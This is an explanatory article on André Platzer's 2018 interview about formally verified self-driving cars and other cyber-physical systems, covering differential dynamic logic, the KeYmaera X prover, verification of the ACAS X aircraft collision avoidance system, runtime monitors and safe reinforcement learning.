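# André Platzer's 2018 Future of Life Institute interview on formally verified AI

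## What the interview is and what Platzer said in it

André Platzer is a computer scientist who works on mathematical proofs of safety for machines that move, such as cars, trains, aircraft and surgical robots. In December 2018 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from new technology, published an interview with him about self-driving cars and similar machines. He argued that these machines need proofs of safety, and that a machine with such a proof can still learn from experience.

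The interview is an article dated 13 December 2018, not a transcript. In *How to Create AI That Can Safely Navigate Our World*, Jolene Creighton (2018) paraphrases most of Platzer's argument and quotes him at intervals, so some of the technical claims are in a journalist's wording. Creighton also frames the article around existential risk from AI, but Platzer's quoted remarks are only about cars, proofs and proof software.

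Platzer was then an associate professor at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where he had worked since finishing his doctorate in 2008. According to his web page, he became a full professor there in 2020 and moved to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany in July 2022. He holds an Alexander von Humboldt Professorship in Karlsruhe, and the Humboldt Foundation lists Bosch, Siemens and Toyota among the companies he has worked with.

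The Future of Life Institute had also funded Platzer, which Creighton does not mention. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Andre Platzer*, records a recommended grant of $200,000 for a project called "Faster Verification of AI-based Cyber-physical Systems". Platzer's group had already used its proof software on ACAS X, a new collision avoidance system for aircraft. That took a lot of effort, which made sense for a system of worldwide importance but would put off most other developers. The grant was meant to reduce this effort. In the first year, the group released the source code of a new theorem prover (a program that checks proofs and helps people build them) and wrote reusable proof procedures for it. The group did not plan to work on models of AI-controlled machines until the second year.

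### The basic concepts, with a car as the example

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software controls physical motion. One example is a car that automatically keeps its distance from the traffic ahead. Several times a second, its computer reads the speed and the gap and sets the brakes or the accelerator. The part of the system that chooses these actions is called the controller. Between choices, the car moves according to physics, and the part of the description that covers this motion is called the plant. A mathematical description of the controller and plant together is a model of the car.

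Nobody can check the software and the physics separately. Platzer gave the reason to Muehlhauser in *André Platzer on Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems*, a 2014 interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute: the software may run without a fault and still give the physical system the wrong input. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second. Stopping from speed v with braking power b takes a distance of v²/(2b), which here is 40 metres. If the program starts to brake 35 metres before a stationary lorry, it runs exactly as written, but the car hits the lorry at about 25 km/h. At 65 km/h the same program stops the car in time, so a tester who tried only that speed would pass it.

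Platzer told Muehlhauser about a case much like this from the start of his doctorate. Somebody showed him a model of the European Train Control System in which the designers had used a few simulations to choose the point where a train starts to brake. A slightly higher speed was enough to cause a collision.

Formal verification means giving a mathematical proof that every behaviour of a modelled system meets a stated requirement. In the braking example, the requirement is that the car never hits the obstacle. The proof keeps the car's speed v and braking deceleration b as variables, so it covers every speed and braking rate, as long as the car starts braking at least v²/(2b) from the obstacle.

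This works well when a person has written the controller's rules. It gets harder when the rules come out of training. A neural network, the most common kind of learned program, passes numbers through a series of layers, and Platzer (2024), in *Intersymbolic AI*, gives the basic step. In slightly simplified notation it is

x′ = f(Ax + c)

where x is a list of numbers (the brightness of each pixel in a camera image, say), A is a table of weights, c is a list of offsets and f is a fixed nonlinear function. The result x′ goes into the next layer, which has its own weights, and the last layer yields the answer. Training adjusts the weights and offsets until the answers fit a set of examples. The arithmetic is easy to follow, but a single weight from the middle of the network means nothing that anyone can state.

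To show what can go wrong, Platzer describes a network trained to recognise rain. If all the rainy pictures were taken at night and all the dry ones during the day, the network may learn to detect darkness and still classify every training picture correctly. Holding back some of the pictures for testing does not expose the mistake, because they have the same flaw.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The learning program, or agent, takes an action, observes the outcome, and becomes more likely to repeat that action in the same situation if the outcome was good and less likely if it was bad. If the outcome is far in the future, the agent uses an estimate. The agent only has to be able to act and observe, and needs no understanding of the system it controls. This makes the method easy to apply, but it is also why so little is known about the resulting behaviour. Platzer notes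 that for a system with continuous motion, this kind of access supports statistical guarantees at most. For example, a million simulated kilometres without a crash would be evidence that a car is safe, but would not prove it.

### The argument, step by step

In the 2018 interview, Platzer begins his argument with self-driving cars, which have to respond safely to whatever they meet. A very simple controller cannot do that. A sophisticated one can do more, but it is far harder to show that its choices are systematically sound. Platzer says the simplicity that makes a system predictable is "somewhat at odds with the flexibility that you need" from AI. Creighton describes the goal as an equilibrium between the two.

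Simple systems can be less safe than one might expect, as an example from Platzer's earlier interview with Muehlhauser shows. The developers of a robot for skull-base surgery had followed their field's best practice and scrutinised their own work. A collaborator at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory then used Platzer's prover and found two subtle flaws in the robot's controllers, one of them a timing error caused by the robot's inertia. Nothing in Platzer's account suggests that the robot learned anything, so the difficulty he describes in 2018 exists even without learning, and learning adds to it.

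In the second step, engineers who have a mathematical model of a car and believe that everything its controller does is safe have to prove it. Creighton says they can use a theorem prover, and the article presents a mathematical correctness proof as the highest safety standard for such systems. Platzer's group had by then built KeYmaera X for this purpose, and much of the article's second half is about it.

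Creighton presents the next step as extending the proof to support a learning agent, so that the agent can become more capable while its safety stays verified. Platzer and his student Nathan Fulton had already published a first version of this in 2018. Creighton doesn't explain the mechanism, but the general idea is that a supervising program lets the agent act freely until it proposes an unsafe action, and then steps in. Platzer said in 2024 that it is fairly obvious a supervisor could interfere, and that the real work is establishing exactly which interference is needed and when. Too much interference also spoils the learning. For example, a car may learn to accelerate at full speed all the time because the supervisor will brake for it.

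The fourth step concerns a car whose model of the world is wrong. In the article's example, the car's software treats another vehicle as speeding up when it is slowing down. A gap that would be ample if the vehicle were speeding up may be far too short if it is slowing down. The proof is still mathematically valid, but it no longer applies to what is happening on the road. Platzer hopes for technology that lets the car quickly correct the error and change to a better model. Doing this quickly is the hard part, because a correction helps only while there is still room to brake.

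The last step, which Platzer named as the next stage of his research, is to give the car several models from the start. A driver following another car cannot tell whether the person in front is looking for a parking space, trying to get somewhere fast or about to change lanes. Each possibility calls for a different response from the car behind. A driver looking for a space may stop abruptly, one in a hurry will probably pull away, and one changing lanes may reveal a slower vehicle that was hidden. Platzer's advice is to carry all of these models and "comply with the ones that may be the best possible explanation of reality".

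Creighton writes of switching between models as they become more or less likely. But if nine drivers in ten are in a hurry, a car that always acts on the most likely model will follow too closely behind the tenth, who is about to park. To guarantee safety, the car has to stay safe under every model that its observations have not yet ruled out, which makes it somewhat slower. Platzer's plural, "the ones", allows this stricter reading, and the research that followed pursued it.

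### Where the article is looser than the science

Creighton writes that a correctness proof shows that a system "always produces the correct output for any given input". This description fits a program that sorts a list, where each input has one right output, but not a car, which at most moments may safely brake, coast or accelerate a little. A safety proof establishes that none of the permitted actions leads to a state that the requirement forbids, but not which action is best.

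The larger problem is that the sentence seems to be about the car itself, but a proof covers a model of the car, with the model's assumptions about brakes, sensors and other traffic. Four years earlier, Platzer had told Muehlhauser that a mistaken assumption leaves one with a "true, undeniable proof, which just does not apply to reality". He distinguished verification, which checks whether one built the system right, from validation, which checks whether one built the right system. In his view, verification reduces the correctness of the whole machine to whether the model is right. This removes the many subtle errors that are possible even with a good model, but whether the model is right remains a difficult question.

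His group's work on ground robots shows how much a safety proof depends on its assumptions. Their first model assumed that all obstacles were stationary, and the robot was provably safe under that assumption. When the researchers let obstacles move at will, the proof failed until they added a limit on the obstacles' speed. The new controller then kept the robot away from narrow doorways, which annoyed the postdocs who tried it out. This caution was justified, because something could come round the corner of a doorway before the robot's sensors could detect it. A robot with a separate, unverified controller did collide with obstacles in simulation. That controller's designers had first treated all obstacles as static, and later overlooked those partly hidden by walls.

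Platzer takes these stories as a point in favor of proofs, because the failed proof attempt exposed an assumption that a few successful test runs would have left hidden. That seems correct, but the stories also seem to count against proofs, since a proof built on the first model would have certified a robot that hits people. Proof is good at exposing what an argument depends on, but it can't reveal a possibility that nobody thought to put into the model. This is why the fourth and fifth steps of the 2018 argument, recovery from a wrong model and the use of several models, are more than refinements.

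### What changed between 2014 and 2024

The 2014 interview barely mentions learning. Muehlhauser had asked about a claim by the roboticist Tod Levitt that robots in open environments would meet events nobody had modelled, and would therefore need decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. Platzer replied that decision theory needs even more models, including models of prior beliefs and of the cost of each action. He also didn't think a robot could always work out its response on the spot, since a correct decision is no help if it arrives half an hour late. He wanted engineers to verify safe responses beforehand.

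Platzer already favoured using several models over one in 2014, but he was then describing a design method in which engineers use different kinds of mathematics for different aspects of a machine. The 2018 interview has a newer idea, a car that carries competing models of the driver ahead and chooses between them while driving.

By 2023 Platzer was describing a division of labour instead of a balance. *On The Relationship of AI And Programs* (Kamburjan, 2023) is an interview with him for ETAPS, a European group of conferences on software science. In it he separates symbolic AI, such as logic, in which every part has a stated meaning, from subsymbolic AI, such as neural networks, in which the parts have none. The subsymbolic part is responsible for optimality and the symbolic part for safety. This is clearer than the equilibrium of 2018, which suggests that each gain in flexibility reduces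 safety. Under the division of labour, the learning agent gives up only the actions that the proof does not permit, though it may still lose some performance, as the robot did at the doorways.

Machine learning can now also help find proofs, whereas in the 2018 article proofs only served to make learning safe. Platzer described to Kamburjan how a variant of AlphaZero, the game-playing algorithm that mastered chess and Go, can learn to find proofs about simple programs. A second agent sets the exercises, so no training data is needed. Platzer also disagreed with the common view that code written by large language models, the programs behind chatbots, needs verification more than human code does, and said both need it equally. The difference, he said, is that a human programmer at least had an intention and some informal reason to believe the program would work, while there is no way to know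 a language model's intention beyond the text it produces.

*Intersymbolic AI* makes this two-way exchange a general programme, and its title is Platzer's name for any combination of the two kinds of AI. The paper calls the tension from 2018 a Catch-22, because in some settings cars and drones cannot operate without learning, but purely data-driven learning lacks the guarantees they need to operate safely. By then, Platzer could cite published combinations for both reinforcement learning and neural network controllers. He was more reserved about wrong models, writing that the approach works for "(limited) uncertainty about the physical model".

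## How a proof of safe driving is built and checked

A safety proof starts from a model of the machine. Platzer's models are hybrid programs, in a small programming language that mixes discrete decisions with differential equations for motion. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, builds the language from six constructs:

| Notation | Effect |
|---|---|
| x := e | sets x to the value of e at once |
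| ?Q | continues if condition Q is true, and otherwise discards the run |
| x′ = f(x) & Q | lets x change at the rate f(x) for any length of time, as long as Q stays true |
| α ∪ β | runs either α or β |
| α; β | runs α and then β |
| α∗ | repeats α any number of times, including none |

By design, a hybrid program does not specify which branch of a choice runs, how long a motion lasts or how often a loop repeats. Nobody knows exactly what the driver ahead will do, and designers may want a simple model even of their own car, one that leaves open whether it accelerates or brakes.

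Take a car at speed v and distance d from a stationary obstacle. It can brake at a rate B or accelerate at a rate A, and at most T seconds pass between its computer's decisions. With a for the current acceleration and t for a clock, the controller and the plant are

ctrl: (?C; a := A) ∪ a := −B

plant: t := 0; {d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T}

The controller either accelerates, provided that some condition C holds, or brakes. Then the clock restarts and the car moves for at most time T, while the distance shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate a. The sign ∧ means "and", and the model requires v ≥ 0 because braking doesn't make a car go backwards. C has yet to be determined.

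Differential dynamic logic (dL) is Platzer's logic for stating and proving what holds after every run of a hybrid program. In dL, the claim that the car is safe has the form

init → [(ctrl; plant)∗] safe

Here init is the starting condition, and the arrow means "if ... then". The square brackets mean "after every run of the program inside". That program is one decision followed by one stretch of motion, and the star repeats the pair any number of times. The requirement, safe, is d ≥ 0. Since a stretch of motion may end at any moment, a condition that holds after every run also holds at every moment during a run.

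A formula with square brackets can be true just because the car never moves, or because a test that always fails leaves the program with no runs. The car's controller avoids the second problem because braking has no test, so it is always available. dL uses angle brackets to state that the car can get somewhere, where ⟨α⟩P means that at least one run of α ends with P true.

### Why the car stays safe

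If C is always true, the car may accelerate at any time. The formula is then false, and every attempt to prove it fails. In *The Logical Path to Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, Platzer (2019) considers the conditions discovered this way the most valuable result of a proof, apart from the proof itself.

To find C, one needs a loop invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every control cycle preserves. The requirement d ≥ 0 is too weak for this. A car one metre from the obstacle at 15 m/s satisfies it, and has crashed a moment later. A better candidate is that the car can still stop in time. Its stopping distance is v²/(2B), so the invariant is

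v² ≤ 2Bd

The proof rule for loops requires three conditions. First, the invariant must hold at the start, which the designers ensure by including it in init. Second, it must imply the requirement, which it does because v² is never negative and B is positive, so d cannot be negative. Third, if the invariant holds before a cycle of ctrl and plant, it must hold afterwards. One can prove this third condition separately for braking and accelerating, because an axiom of dL makes [α ∪ β]P true exactly when [α]P and [β]P are both true.

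While the car brakes, v² changes at the rate 2v × (−B) and 2Bd changes at the rate 2B × (−v). These rates are equal, so the difference between v² and 2Bd stays constant, and the invariant continues to hold however long the car brakes.

If the car accelerates for t seconds, its speed rises to v + At and it covers vt + At²/2. The invariant then holds if

(v + At)² ≤ 2B(d − vt − At²/2)

Solving for d gives

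d ≥ v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(At²/2 + vt)

The right-hand side grows with t, so it is enough to check the longest possible wait, t = T. This is the missing condition C:

d ≥ v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(AT²/2 + Tv)

Let v = 15 m/s (54 km/h), B = 5 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and T = 0.5 s. The threshold is then 22.5 + 1.4 × 7.75 = 33.35 m. With 40 m left, the car may accelerate. Half a second later it is moving at 16 m/s with 32.25 m left and needs 25.6 m to stop, so the invariant still holds. The threshold at this speed is 37.15 m, so the car must now brake. Braking preserves the spare 6.65 m, which is just enough for another half-second of acceleration once the car has slowed to 9 m/s.

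The car has to brake when it is 30 m from the obstacle, although it could stop within 22.5 m. If it accelerated for half a second instead, it would be travelling at 16 m/s with 22.25 m left. Even with full braking, it would then hit the obstacle at about 21 km/h.

Prebet and Platzer (2026), in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, use the same threshold and show where it comes from. They start with an idealised car whose computer reacts at the exact instant the limit is reached. The proof is easier for that car, and the threshold is just the stopping distance, which is 22.5 m in the example. They then adapt the proof to a car that makes decisions at timed intervals, in four small steps that a prover can check. Deciding only every half-second adds 10.85 m to the threshold in the example.

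The argument covers trips of any length because if the invariant holds at the start and each cycle preserves it, it holds after one cycle, then after two, and so on. Like the simpler braking proof earlier, this proof covers every speed, whereas test drives can only try a finite number of speeds and trip lengths.

Under the proof, the car may either accelerate or brake at 40 m. A control envelope is a proved description of all the actions a controller may take. A learning program can choose freely among those actions, and a method called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a check that the car's computer can run.

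### The prover and its small kernel

The derivation above is short enough to check by hand. Proofs about trains or aircraft are much longer, and people make mistakes in them, so Platzer's theorem prover, KeYmaera X, checks every step. The user or an automatic search applies tactics, small programs that carry out proof steps. For a simple car model, a few lines of tactics can supply the invariant, split the controller into cases, solve the equations of motion and send the remaining inequalities to a solver.

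Platzer told Creighton that correctness depended on some 66,000 lines of code in the previous prover, KeYmaera, and on 2,000 in the new one, KeYmaera X. The group's publications support these figures. In *KeYmaera X*, the 2015 system description, Fulton, Mitsch and colleagues put the kernel at about 1,700 lines, plus another 1,700 for reading and printing formulas. The kernel is the part in which a mistake could let a false theorem through. In the slides of the accompanying 2015 talk, also titled *KeYmaera X*, they list 65,989 lines for KeYmaera and 1,682 for its successor. They warn that such self-reported counts, across different programming languages and styles, should be treated with caution. The current KeYmaera X web page gives about 2,000 lines.

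The kernel mostly consists of the axioms of dL, 49 of them in 2015, and a rule for substituting actual programs and conditions into them. Each axiom is a single formula that looks almost the same as in the published papers, so a person can compare the two. Only the kernel can create a proof certificate, the data object that records what follows from what, though the rest of the software can read certificates. A faulty tactic may waste time or miss a proof that exists, but it cannot certify a false theorem.

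This is why a small kernel permits bold automation. Without it, someone would have to check each new search method for errors. *Research Interests of André Platzer* mentions "aggressive, speculative proof search" as one of the things the design makes possible, and Platzer told Creighton that automation can be "much more courageous" with a safety net underneath. An early gain came in one case study, where KeYmaera X automated the roughly 60% of steps that users of the old prover had carried out by hand.

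Trusting the proof also means trusting software outside the 2,000 lines. The car's proof ends in inequalities between real numbers, which KeYmaera X sends to Mathematica, a commercial mathematics package, or to Z3, a solver from Microsoft. An algorithm can in principle settle every such question, but the computing time can grow doubly exponentially. Some solvers also produce a proof of their answer, but Platzer says these can only handle small problems. For one class of formulas, KeYmaera X can check a witness, so the solver's answer need not be trusted. This method works up to medium complexity. The kernel also depends on the programming language Scala working correctly.

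In 2017 members of the group and their collaborators used two general-purpose provers, Isabelle/HOL and Coq, to verify that dL is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. A false theorem therefore seems more likely to come from a mistake in the arithmetic than from a mistake in the logic.

### An industrial test: collision avoidance in aircraft

ACAS X, the aircraft system that made Platzer's group want to reduce the effort of verification, is a US Federal Aviation Administration project. When another aircraft comes too close, ACAS X advises the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed, but never to turn. This is meant to keep the two aircraft from coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time. The developers computed a large table of scores from a probabilistic model of how aircraft fly, and in flight the software picks the advisory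 with the best score.

In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues counted 29,212,664 regions in this table, far too many to verify directly. So they worked out a safe region for each advisory, the set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory will avoid the intruder. For "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", they traced the lowest path a complying pilot could fly, a curve at a quarter of gravitational acceleration followed by a straight climb. The aircraft is safe from an intruder that stays below that path or far enough to the side.

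They then proved a formula with the same structure as the car's. A new advisory has to pass a test for the safe region, just as the car has to pass C before it accelerates. The conclusion is that the aircraft never come too close, however many advisories follow one another. Their simplest version assumes that the pilot reacts at once. Others allow the pilot up to five seconds to react, or three if the advisory strengthens an earlier one.

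*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) still makes strong assumptions: the software knows all positions and speeds exactly, the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, and the pilot's own aircraft does not turn. The analysis also covers only the table, not the corrections that ACAS X makes in flight, for example near the ground.

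The researchers compared the table with their safe regions and found that some of its advisories were provably safe. Others could bring a pilot who followed them too close to the intruder, and the researchers reported these counterexamples to the developers. Some mismatches were not defects, because in their 2015 analysis the researchers rejected any advisory that would be unsafe if the pilot followed it forever, even if ACAS X would have reversed it in time. The 2016 paper therefore added regions for advisories that a later one can still correct, which revealed more unexpected behaviour. The work was useful to the developers, but the proof covers the safe regions and does not establish that ACAS X prevents every collision.

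The assumption that the intruder flies straight is probably the weakest, since a pilot who sees another aircraft approaching is likely to swerve. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, removed it by treating the encounter as a game in which each pilot decides independently. They proved that from suitable starting positions the pilot can avoid a collision whatever the intruder does, within limits on how sharply the intruder can manoeuvre. Some limit is necessary because no strategy is certain to work against a more agile intruder.

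The 2026 paper by Prebet and Platzer gives some idea of the effort involved. The ACAS X researchers had described the safe region in two equivalent ways, one convenient for proofs and one that a computer can evaluate quickly. Moving the safety proof from the first description to the second took over 200 tactics by hand, compared with 16 using Prebet and Platzer's method.

### Comparison with other provers

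Platzer told Creighton that KeYmaera X goes "far beyond in rigor" what anyone else does for cyber-physical systems. This is plausible if the comparison is with tools that compute a machine's possible motions numerically. According to the 2015 slides, two such tools, Flow∗ and SpaceEx, have 25,000 and 100,000 lines of critical code.

In *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*, Qian and Platzer (2026) found errors in tools that enclose all solutions of a differential equation, over a fixed period, in a polynomial with an error margin. They showed that if an enclosure passes the usual mathematical test, dL can prove it correct, so a separate program can check a tool's output as a certificate. They wrote such a checker in Lean 4, another general-purpose prover, and gave it 17 certificates. It accepted all 8 from Ariadne and rejected all 9 from Flow∗ and JuliaReach. A rejection does not prove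 that the enclosure is wrong, but these rejections led the researchers to bugs in both tools and to other problems for which the tools computed wrong enclosures.

KeYmaera X did poorly on the same task. On one benchmark it verified 10 of 10,001 steps in 459 seconds, while the Lean checker verified all of them in 103 seconds. KeYmaera X sends even calculations with concrete numbers to external solvers, which is slow. The Lean checker is fast partly because it runs as a compiled program and doesn't write out the full proof, so its users have to trust Lean's compiler as well.

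Platzer's claim goes too far if general-purpose provers are included. The same slides list 396 lines for the kernel of HOL Light and 8,113 for that of Isabelle, so KeYmaera X is not the smallest. HOL Light's kernel has no axioms about motion, so users have to derive everything about differential equations from basic mathematics, which is more work but leaves less to take on trust. Researchers have also built tools for cyber-physical systems on general-purpose provers, including IsaVODEs in Isabelle and Plaidypvs, which embeds dL in PVS. Platzer's colleagues used Isabelle/HOL and Coq to check that dL is sound, so they evidently consider these at least as trustworthy as their own prover.

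Automation is the stronger argument for KeYmaera X. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* that KeYmaera X's automatic search outperforms even hand-written scripts in other provers for such systems. Platzer co-wrote the paper, so the comparison is not independent.

### Proofs written by language models

Kabra and colleagues also tested how much of the remaining manual work a language model can do. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a guide to the tactic language and a formula to prove. GPT-5 analysed the problem and proposed a proof script, which KeYmaera X ran. If the script failed, GPT-5 summarised what had gone wrong and tried again. Each problem had a budget of eight runs and $24 of model use.

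The five test problems included a train with air brakes, a chemical reaction and the cooling of a nuclear power plant. GPT-5 proved all five, including the cooling problem, which had taken a human expert three days. The existing automation of KeYmaera X proved none, but this is less surprising than GPT-5's success because the researchers had designed the problems to be hard. When GPT-5 received a plain list of its earlier attempts instead of the summaries, it proved only two.

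In another of the problems, a forest department adds predators and prey at unpredictable intervals and has to keep both populations above a minimum. It can do this by topping them up to the equilibrium, where neither population changes, so the length of the next interval doesn't matter. GPT-5 found a 49-line script that proves this, including the loop invariant. The result doesn't depend on trusting GPT-5, because a wrong script fails. This is an example of what the 2018 interview called courageous automation, although Platzer did not mention this search method then.

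The researchers then set a harder task, in which the program had to find the control envelope and some of the starting assumptions itself. It succeeded on four of the five problems. KeYmaera X can check that a controller staying within such an envelope never violates the requirement or runs out of permitted actions. A person still has to read the starting assumptions the language model added, because KeYmaera X can't check whether they are realistic.

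## How a learning controller is kept within the proof

The proof about the model car applies to a real car only if the real car's software follows the proved rules and the car moves as the equations predict. Either condition can fail, because a learned program may propose any action and brakes grip less well in the rain. Platzer's group therefore has the car's computer check both conditions while the car is driving.

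### Turning a proved model into a runtime check

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) compares what the machine does with what the model allows, so that an alarm can come while the car still has room to stop. Checking only the requirement, d ≥ 0, would raise the alarm after the car had crashed. Checking the loop invariant, v² ≤ 2Bd, would also raise it too late, because once the invariant is false even full braking can't prevent a crash.

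The computer takes one reading before each cycle and one after it. Let d and v be the distance and speed before, and d⁺ and v⁺ the values after. The change fits the model if this dL formula is true:

⟨ctrl; plant⟩(d = d⁺ ∧ v = v⁺)

The condition is that at least one run of the program leads from the first reading to the second. A car cannot check this quickly because the program contains choices and differential equations. ModelPlex therefore uses the theorem prover beforehand to derive an arithmetic formula that implies the condition, so the computer only has to insert numbers on the road. The formula may be stricter than necessary, which causes false alarms, but it never accepts a change that the model rules out.

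A controller monitor is the part of this check that concerns the chosen action. For the car it is

a⁺ = −B ∨ (a⁺ = A ∧ C)

where ∨ means "or" and C is the condition from the safety proof, that the car is far enough from the obstacle to accelerate. The monitor also requires d⁺ = d and v⁺ = v, since choosing an action does not move the car.

A model monitor also checks the motion that follows. After t seconds, with t between 0 and T, it requires

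v⁺ = v + at and d⁺ = d − vt − at²/2

The car that accelerated when it was 40 m from the obstacle should be moving at 16 m/s half a second later, with 32.25 m left. If the sensors report 31 m, the model monitor's check fails. The obstacle may be rolling towards the car, or a sensor may be wrong. The invariant still holds, because the car needs only 25.6 m to stop, so the model monitor raises the alarm earlier than a check of the invariant would.

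An alarm can still come too late if the deviation is large. Mitsch and Platzer add a prediction monitor, which checks before each action whether a deviation of limited size could make the system unsafe by the next decision. The size must be limited because no check can protect a machine whose motion may differ from the model by any amount.

### Overriding an unsafe action

The monitors can check the actions an untrusted program proposes and replace the unsafe ones. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) describes software that turns a proved model into machine code that does this. Its example is a robot that drives along a corridor at any speed up to V and makes a decision at least every ε seconds. The robot may drive if its distance d from an obstacle is at least εV, because then even at top speed it cannot reach the obstacle before its next decision. Otherwise it has to stop.

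In each cycle, the untrusted program proposes a speed. If the controller monitor accepts it, the robot drives at that speed, and if not, it stops. After the robot has moved for t seconds, the code checks that t ≤ ε and

d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t)

so that the remaining distance is enough for the rest of the cycle. This is looser than requiring the exact predicted position, and it allows for small sensor errors. The code also has to deal with rounding, because the proof is about real numbers and the robot's processor uses 32-bit integers. It stores each quantity as a lower and an upper bound, so a comparison can come out as true, false or unknown. If the controller monitor's result is unknown, the robot stops.

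If the check on the motion fails, the verified code cannot provide a safe action. It exits the loop with an error message, and any recovery depends on unverified code.

Overriding a learning controller can also make the machine useless. *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2021) describes a verified fallback controller for avoiding collisions, built by a team at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues warn in the paper that the fallback and the main controller can interfere with each other and block progress towards the goal. For example, a robot may repeatedly select the same forbidden move and stop each time.

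### Offering only proved actions

Justified speculative control is reinforcement learning restricted to proved actions for as long as the model monitor passes. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, introduced it in 2018, partly with the Future of Life Institute's grant. The loop works as follows:

1. The agent starts in a state that satisfies init, the starting condition of the proof.
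2. The model monitor checks whether the last action and the motion after it fit the model. Before the first action there is nothing to compare, so the check passes.
3. If the check passes, the program removes every action that the controller monitor rejects, and the agent chooses among the rest.
4. If the check fails, the agent may choose any action.
5. The car carries out the action, the agent learns from the result, and the loop returns to step 2.

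The theorem assumes a proved formula init → [(ctrl; plant)∗] safe and an accurately modelled environment, meaning that whenever the controller allows an action, the state that follows in reality is one that the plant can produce. Under these conditions, every state the agent reaches is safe, because each step is one cycle of the proved loop and so preserves the loop invariant. This holds however the agent chooses among the permitted actions, so the theorem covers any learning algorithm, both during training and once the policy (the learned rule for choosing actions) is finished. The theorem does not establish that the environment is accurately modelled, and the model monitor can detect a deviation only after it has happened.

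### The cruise-control experiments

Fulton and Platzer tested the method in a simple simulation of one car following another. The following car could brake, accelerate or keep its speed relative to the lead car. The agent used Q-learning, an old method that keeps a table of estimates of the long-term reward for each action in each state. After training, they ran the policy from 12,848 starting states, leaving out those from which even full braking would end in a crash. In a second experiment, the simulator had a 5% chance of moving the cars two units closer together, which the model does not allow.

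| Training | Policy | Crashed | Lost the lead car | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | Restricted | 0 | 12,559 | 289 |
| 1,000 steps | Ordinary | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| 100,000 steps | Restricted | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| 100,000 steps | Ordinary | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| 1,000 steps, with errors | Restricted | 3 | 12,539 | 306 |
| 1,000 steps, with errors | Ordinary | 10,950 | 1,745 | 153 |

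The restricted policy never crashed in the accurately modelled environment, as the theorem guarantees, but it braked too often and lost the lead car from about 98% of the starting states. According to the paper's text, the method has fewer such failures than ordinary Q-learning, but the paper's table shows almost six times as many. Some of the increase must come from starting states where the ordinary policy crashed instead.

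The only requirement was that the cars never collide, so a car that always drops back meets it. Whether a car keeps up depends on the reward and the learning algorithm, and this algorithm was weak. Even after 100,000 steps, ordinary Q-learning crashed from 82% of the starting states. The experiment therefore supports the safety theorem but gives little evidence of how well a capable learner would drive within the same limits.

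With these errors, the theorem's condition no longer held. The restricted policy crashed from 3 starting states, compared with 10,950 for the ordinary policy. After 100,000 steps, the restricted policy crashed from 5 and the ordinary one from 10,561. The restriction was still useful when the model was slightly wrong, though nothing guaranteed that it would be.

Once the model fails, the agent may take any action, because the proof no longer shows which actions are safe and the usual fallback may itself have stopped working, as when the brakes fail. For most surprises on the road, though, braking is probably still better than experimenting. Fulton and Platzer also tried rewarding the agent for returning to states that fit the model. At a 50% error rate, this reduced the number of crashing states from 41 to 34, and at 5% from 3 to 2, a difference that could easily be chance.

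### Keeping several models

In the 2018 interview, Platzer said the next stage was a car with several models of the driver ahead. Fulton and Platzer outlined such a method that year in *Safe AI for CPS* and gave the theorems and experiments in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They call the method model update learning. Each model in the set has its own safety proof, controller monitor and model monitor. In every cycle, the program discards any model whose model monitor fails on the latest reading. The agent then chooses among the actions that all the remaining models permit.

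Suppose that two cars are travelling at 15 m/s, 8 m apart. As before, the car behind makes a decision every half-second and can brake at 5 m/s² or accelerate at 2 m/s², but now it can also hold its speed. The three possibilities from the interview might become these models, with invented numbers:

| Driver ahead | Predicted motion | Gap needed to hold speed | Gap needed to accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
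| In a hurry | Accelerates at 1 m/s² | 0 m | 0.15 m |
| Changing lanes | Accelerates at 1 m/s², then pulls out and reveals a vehicle moving at 10 m/s | 5 m | 6.35 m |
| Looking for a parking space | Brakes at 5 m/s² to a stop | 7.5 m | 10.85 m |

The gaps are just large enough for the car behind to act for half a second and then avoid a collision by braking. For the lane change, this holds if the hidden vehicle is at least as far away as the visible one. With a gap of 8 m, the car may hold its speed under all three models, but it must not accelerate because the parking model rules that out.

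If the driver ahead is in a hurry, half a second later the sensors show the lead car moving at 15.5 m/s and a gap of 8.125 m. This refutes the parking model. The other two models have predicted the same motion so far, so both stay in the set, and both now allow the car to accelerate. If the parking model were still in the set, the car would need a gap of 9.33 m to accelerate.

If the lead driver is parking, the sensors show 12.5 m/s and a gap of 7.375 m, which fit only the parking model. The car has to brake at once, and it stops half a metre behind the lead car. If it had accelerated at the start, on the assumption that the lead driver was in a hurry, it would have hit the lead car at a closing speed of about 13 km/h despite full braking.

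Under the safety theorem, every state the car reaches is safe if an accurate model is in the set from the start and if, in every state, at least one action is safe under all the remaining models. Observations never rule out the accurate model, so that model's controller monitor restricts every action the car takes, and its safety proof always applies.

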